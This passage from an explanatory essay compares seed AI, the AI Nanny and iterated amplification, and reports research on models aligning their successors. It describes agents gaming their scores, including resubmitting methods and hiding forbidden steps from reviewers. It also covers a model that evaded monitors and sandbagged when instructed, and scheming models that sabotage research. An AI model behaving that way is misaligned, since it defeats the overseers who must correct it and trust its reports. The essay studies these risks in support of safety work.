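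A model can also help by finding better ways to train other models. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help align their successors as well as develop them. An early attempt was *A3* (2026), an agent by Zhang, Sleight and Benton that retrained models to reduce problems such as political bias and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

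*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger effort, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. They could not train the target model on their own answers or a stronger model's, so any improvement had to come from the method.

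Chen and colleagues judged success mainly by published tests. A method's score on each test is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. Raising a result from 40 to 85 out of 100, for instance, gains 45 of a possible 60 points and scores 0.75. They combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

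The researchers kept one further test hidden from the agents, and on it the leading method improved the target model for all ten failures. The selected methods also helped with almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, when the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't generalize.

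For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent.

The conditions favored the agents. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas, given more time. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. Each agent cost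 about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure. The code and tests are public, so other groups can try to repeat the results.

A monitoring system found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the reviewer, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

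Most of the target models were far smaller than Claude, so the stronger system was aligning the weaker one. In one early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 instead wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 to Sonnet's 156 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and gave the model a Petri alignment score of 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

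This comes closest to a model aligning its own successor, but the gap in ability was tiny and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training. Petri also supplied both Sonnet's target and the final score. An independent test of failures that Sonnet had not tried to fix would be more convincing, particularly after the new model had trained further on other tasks.

### The circularity objection

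If people can't check a successor themselves, they may have to trust another model to do it. But they then need a reason to trust that model, since one with bad goals could approve a successor that shares them. They would also need a reason to trust any further model they used to check the first.

A model could also give false assurance by mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no model tries to sabotage it. Many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success, and on these the agents and the people checking them may overlook the same errors. They could then produce a persuasive but wrong safety assessment of a misaligned successor. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with finding no solution, in which case developers would at least know they had failed.

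In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks there is a way around the problem of needing safe AI to make AI safe. In the previous essay in the series, he described two feedback loops, one in which AI makes AI more capable and another in which it makes AI safer. He worries that the first will speed up while the second is held back by its dependence on people, who are few and work slowly.

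Carlsmith first replies that the initial system only has to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so it doesn't have to be a superintelligence. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this more modest system, and people who couldn't might still manage to build the modest system and then use its help to align a superintelligence. Checking research at the level of human experts should also be much easier than checking superhuman research.

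His second reply is that people can consider the source of a piece of work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. Similarly, researchers can study how a model behaves on tasks they can check and use this to judge how far to trust it on harder ones. But Carlsmith adds that a superintelligent Bob could easily invent the story. The same evidence is therefore weaker when it comes from a more capable model.

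The order in which research is automated matters most. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can test by experiment from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples of conceptual research include the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. People have a good record of settling experimental questions but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy. He would therefore automate the experimental work first, use it to improve the methods for checking models, and then use those methods to automate the conceptual work.

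This plan avoids circularity only if people can build a trustworthy experimental researcher without first needing AI to make major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they can. Work by Chen and colleagues gives him some support, but they chose failures that already had tests. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

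Readers of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong raised a related difficulty in the comments. A person can often check a model's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but has nothing to check if the claim is that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that automating other sciences, or research on AI capabilities, involves much the same problem, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. Another commenter doubted that capabilities and alignment research are so similar, arguing that companies can eventually measure capability by revenue and can recover from failed attempts, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may allow no second try. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research could be inherently easier to automate.

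Using a model to align its successor becomes harder if the model is *scheming*, meaning that it hides its real goals to gain power. A scheming model might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Checks on the finished work might catch the sabotage, but they can't show how much better the work could have been. Carlsmith hopes that early automated researchers won't be schemers, or that tests will catch those that are. As a last resort, developers might get useful work from a scheming model by confining it and checking everything it produces, but he finds this "quite scary". He thinks developers would still have to slow capabilities work to leave enough time for alignment.

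### When written reasoning gets harder to monitor

A supervisor can judge where an answer came from by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A weaker model can do some of this reading, because a stated plan to cheat is often easier to notice than cheating in the finished work. Chen and colleagues' monitor read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. One agent described resubmitting its method as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

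This kind of check worked less well on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

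According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol did. This is reassuring only if the system that raises the flags still catches misbehaviour as reliably as before. The worrying results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do rather than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

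OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as a further layer. It also concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. They could, for example, look inside the network or test its behaviour in many situations. Neither method would remove the circularity objection, but it would be harder for a model to fool several kinds of check than one.

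Competition could make written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They were less worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring models' written reasoning.

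## Where do the three proposals differ?

All three proposals become harder to carry out if people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning. Iterated amplification is affected most, because its overseer has to see why each new model acts as it does. Yudkowsky assumed from the start that an AI could hide its thoughts, so he wanted one that had no reason to hide them. Goertzel expected to find the nanny's goals written in its program. Their assumptions differ partly because they wanted the first system to have different tasks concerning its successor.

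| | Seed AI | AI nanny | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first system does about its successor | Turns itself into the successor | Prevents one for up to 200 years, then hands over to it | Helps a person train it |
| What has to be right beforehand | The AI's desire to have its goals corrected | The goals, their order of priority and the limits on the AI's intelligence | The person's judgement, and a training method that preserves it |
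| What carries forward | Correctable goals | Fixed goals and a time limit | Trained judgement and a willingness to accept correction |
| When people can intervene | Until takeoff, or during a pause that the AI accepts | Until they switch it on; after that, only by persuading it | Throughout training, if they notice a problem |
| Expected takeoff | Weeks or hours | Slow enough to build the nanny first | Gradual |
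| What failure would look like | A sudden and permanent loss of control | Lasting rule by an AI with the wrong goals, or a rival AI that arrives first | A slow decline that passes every test |

### Limits, speed and control

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed most sharply about limiting an AI's intelligence. Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He thought such a safeguard might work in the short term but would eventually fail completely. Goertzel relied on limited intelligence and accepted that the nanny couldn't make itself dramatically more intelligent. Both could be right if the limit held for 200 years and people used the time well, but Goertzel had no evidence about how long it would hold.

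The nanny also needs the most work in advance. Yudkowsky expected some of a seed AI's goals to be wrong and wanted the AI to help find the mistakes. Christiano's method could start with a model too weak to do harm. The nanny starts with control of the world and a strong inhibition against changing its goals, so its programmers have to get those goals nearly right the first time. This supports Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that a safe nanny would be almost as hard to program as a Friendly AI.

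Christiano limited the size of each step, but not how fast the steps come or how intelligent the final system could be. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), he says that the rounds should run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long. If ordinary training could produce a superintelligence in a week, people would have a week to notice that something had gone wrong. Christiano expects AI in general to develop gradually, but his method doesn't guarantee that it will.

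The systems would also respond differently to an order they disagreed with. Suppose an engineer wants to switch one off to repair a fault it is sure doesn't exist. A young Friendly AI would agree, because the request is evidence that it has made a mistake. Once it could predict everything the engineer might say, it would agree only if it concluded that the engineer had valid reasons. The nanny would have to consider the engineer's view with an open mind, but it would also have a goal of staying in control. A model trained by iterated amplification should let the engineer switch it off simply because the engineer wants to.

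Christiano preferred this because an AI that pursued somebody's long-term values might take power away from that person for a while, to expand faster or keep the person safer. He calls such an AI aligned but not corrigible. A corrigible AI leaves people in charge even when they would be better off in the long run without that power. This protects them from an AI that is wrong about their interests. But as the same explainer points out, the user may have bad intentions, so somebody still has to decide who may use the AI.

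### One laboratory, three plans

Suppose a laboratory has a model that can do most of the work of designing the next one. Leading AI companies are getting close to this. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and at 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November.

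Yudkowsky would have the model redesign itself, but only after its programmers had evidence that it treated its goals as correctable and would slow down when asked. For systems too primitive to understand such a request, he proposed an *improvements counter*, simple code that any self-improving program could include. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, the counter might block further improvements and alert the programmers once it made 50,000 within 24 hours. If the total still rose to 51,000, the counter would save the program and shut it down. It would check after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff driven by a few very good improvements.

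AI companies now watch for something similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes Anthropic's filing for its public share sale, which warns that the company may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The newsletter Way Into AI, in *What mattered · week 47* (2026), reports that OpenAI has given its first "High" rating for self-improvement. But a company has to decide for itself that it has crossed such a threshold and then choose what to do, whereas Yudkowsky's counter would stop the program automatically at any hour.

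Yudkowsky also described a counter that ignores improvements the programmers have approved, so that they could let the program run at full speed while they watched it. At 10,000 improvements an hour, they would have to approve its work at least every five hours, which could easily become a formality. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, the technology policy professor Thomas Cao warns that engineers may become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. He would measure human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it is. A programmer who approved the work every five hours without reading it would meet the counter's requirement but do badly on Cao's measure.

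The larger difference from seed AI is that the laboratory's model designs a separate successor, which gets its goals from a new training run. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's Astra can usefully edit a language model's weights directly, which may narrow this difference.

Goertzel wanted the laboratory to prevent the model from designing anything more intelligent. The laboratory would give the model fixed goals, connect it to surveillance systems and robots, and use it to stop other laboratories from building a more intelligent system too. Goertzel set no tests for the model to pass, but thought its builders should learn how it behaved in practice before trusting it with much power. A trial in one city might reveal that the model misunderstood its goals, but it couldn't show how the model would behave once nobody could switch it off.

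OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its agents each resemble part of the AI Nanny plan. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Cybernews. But each company's measures apply only to its own work, and people at the company can reverse them. A nanny would need authority over every laboratory, including those whose owners and governments objected.

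Christiano would have the model help a person train the next one. Before relying on the new model, he would want evidence that the person and several copies of the old model were together more capable than the new one, that they could see why it acted as it did, and that a search for its worst behaviour had found nothing catastrophic. Even then, the laboratory would have to keep the new model out of jobs where one error could be disastrous, because Christiano wanted his method to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe intentionally, not to prevent mistakes.

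The closest current example is Claude Sonnet 5 writing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike in Christiano's plan, Sonnet worked towards a score from an outside test, and nothing ensured that it stayed ahead of the model it was training. Anthropic also reported only one step, while Christiano's argument requires every step in a long series to preserve alignment.

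OpenAI's account of who came up with the ideas for its recent models suggests that AI may help build its successors before it helps much to supervise them. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first main stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring said that people had come up with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections from one company, but they fit Carlsmith's worry that AI will speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research.

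### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

The proposals overlap most in what Yudkowsky hoped a successful seed AI would become. His Transition Guide would be a superintelligence that safely developed nanotechnology and other powerful technologies and helped people through the changes that followed. He expected it to have nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially. It might then become, or create, a *Sysop*, or "system operator," that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing, harming or altering people without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people could otherwise do as they liked. In one of his examples, a man can do anything with the matter he controls except turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house.

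Yudkowsky's argument for a Sysop is close to Goertzel's argument for a nanny. Yudkowsky considered a world in which many AIs reached superintelligence separately and each governed its own territory. If each had a one-in-50 chance of being an aggressor, the chance that 100 of them included no aggressor would be only about 13 per cent. A single aggressor might conquer every territory that lacked strong enough defences. But if defences were perfect, nobody could stop a cruel ruler from torturing the inhabitants of its territory. Yudkowsky concluded that one system would probably have to enforce basic protections everywhere. Like Goertzel, he answered fears about giving one system so much power by arguing that an AI need not share the human tendency to abuse power.

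A Sysop would differ from the nanny in its rules as well as its intelligence. It would protect each person against everyone else, including a majority, whereas the nanny avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose. The nanny bans dangerous research, but a Sysop might be able to permit much of it and step in only when someone was about to cause harm. The nanny must also give up its role within 200 years, while Yudkowsky set no end date for a Sysop.

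Goertzel and Yudkowsky also gave programmers different roles. Goertzel's programmers would write the AI Nanny's powers into it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out whether a Sysop was a good idea. If it found that several independent civilizations would be safer, it should choose those instead. Yudkowsky's approach avoids fixing a form of government in advance, but it leaves a major political decision to the AI.

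Yudkowsky saw no good reason for a Transition Guide to hold back from racing to superintelligence, provided that power corrupts only humans. He allowed for a controlled ascent, in which the AI pauses while its programmers catch up, a small version of the nanny's delay. But he thought it was probably impossible to justify a permanent delay, or a series of temporary delays used as an excuse for losing one's nerve. Goertzel's suggestion of relaunching the nanny every 200 years could turn into such a series.

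### Combining the proposals

The nanny has to give way to a more intelligent AI, so Goertzel's plan ends with the problem Yudkowsky wanted to solve first. But none of the nanny's seven goals is to help solve that problem. Hubinger saw a similar weakness in a different proposal, an AI that works only on science and engineering and never thinks about people. Its advances in technology would make the next AI easier to build, but it couldn't help align that AI. If a nanny abolished disease and scarcity while alignment research made no progress, people would be no better prepared for the nanny's successor.

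Iterated amplification could in principle train either a nanny or a Transition Guide. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* counts it as a partial success if the method only produces a tool that helps people design a safer AI in some other way. Such a tool might find conflicts between a nanny's goals, or look for a way around the proof obstacle that a self-rewriting AI faces.

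Training the nanny by iterated amplification would be awkward, because a corrigible model gives in to its operators and a nanny must sometimes refuse. Christiano also expected people to train many models with narrower abilities, not one model that governed everybody. The explainer notes that a model could become recursively self-improving by finding better ways to amplify and distill itself. Christiano agreed but didn't think this form of self-improvement was special, since an AI might equally well improve itself by building new computers or changing how it learns.

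In a more modest combination without an AI ruler, governments could limit the largest training runs while researchers used amplified models to study alignment. Laboratories could then let models redesign their successors in small steps, with a counter that stopped the process if it went too fast. But the limits would have to cover every serious competitor, and people would still need a way to check the models' research.

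### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger judged plans for building safe advanced AI by four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, *training competitiveness* and *performance competitiveness*. A plan is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. He included the last two criteria because a safe plan can still be useless. Doing nothing, for example, can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the danger from other people's AI either. He considered only systems built by machine learning, so he assessed iterated amplification but not seed AI or the nanny. The judgements of those two below are not his.

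The outer alignment of amplification by imitation depends on HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger saw some hope in this because the designers can control what the people in the tree do. Yudkowsky's target also has an advantage, because the AI is supposed to pursue what its programmers were trying to describe rather than their first description of it, but much then depends on how well the AI works out what they meant. The nanny does worst on outer alignment because its goals conflict and Goertzel gave no rule for settling the conflicts.

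Inner alignment is difficult for all three. With amplification, it depends on the overseer catching deception early. A seed AI or nanny with goals written in readable code would avoid part of this difficulty. If developers built either one from a language model, they would lose that advantage and have fewer chances to correct a mistake, because a nanny that already controls the world's robots is harder to retrain than a model that fails a test in a laboratory.

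Amplification probably does best on training competitiveness, though this is uncertain. Cotra writes in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that Christiano wants the finished model to cost about as much to run as its competitors, but she leaves the cost of training open. Hubinger writes that the method could fail if the models were too opaque to pass the overseer's inspection. A team building a seed AI could lose to a team that skipped the work on goals, since an AI can take off without it. A team building a nanny would need an even longer lead, since it would have to install surveillance and robots around the world as well as build the AI.

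Seed AI does best on performance competitiveness, because a system that successfully improved itself without limit would outperform the other two. Hubinger expected amplification to be competitive at work that is mainly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not at tasks that need fine motor control. The nanny would eventually fall behind an unrestricted AI, because it is not allowed to improve itself quickly. Under Goertzel's plan, the nanny would prevent anyone from building such a rival, so it would need to be ahead only until it took control.
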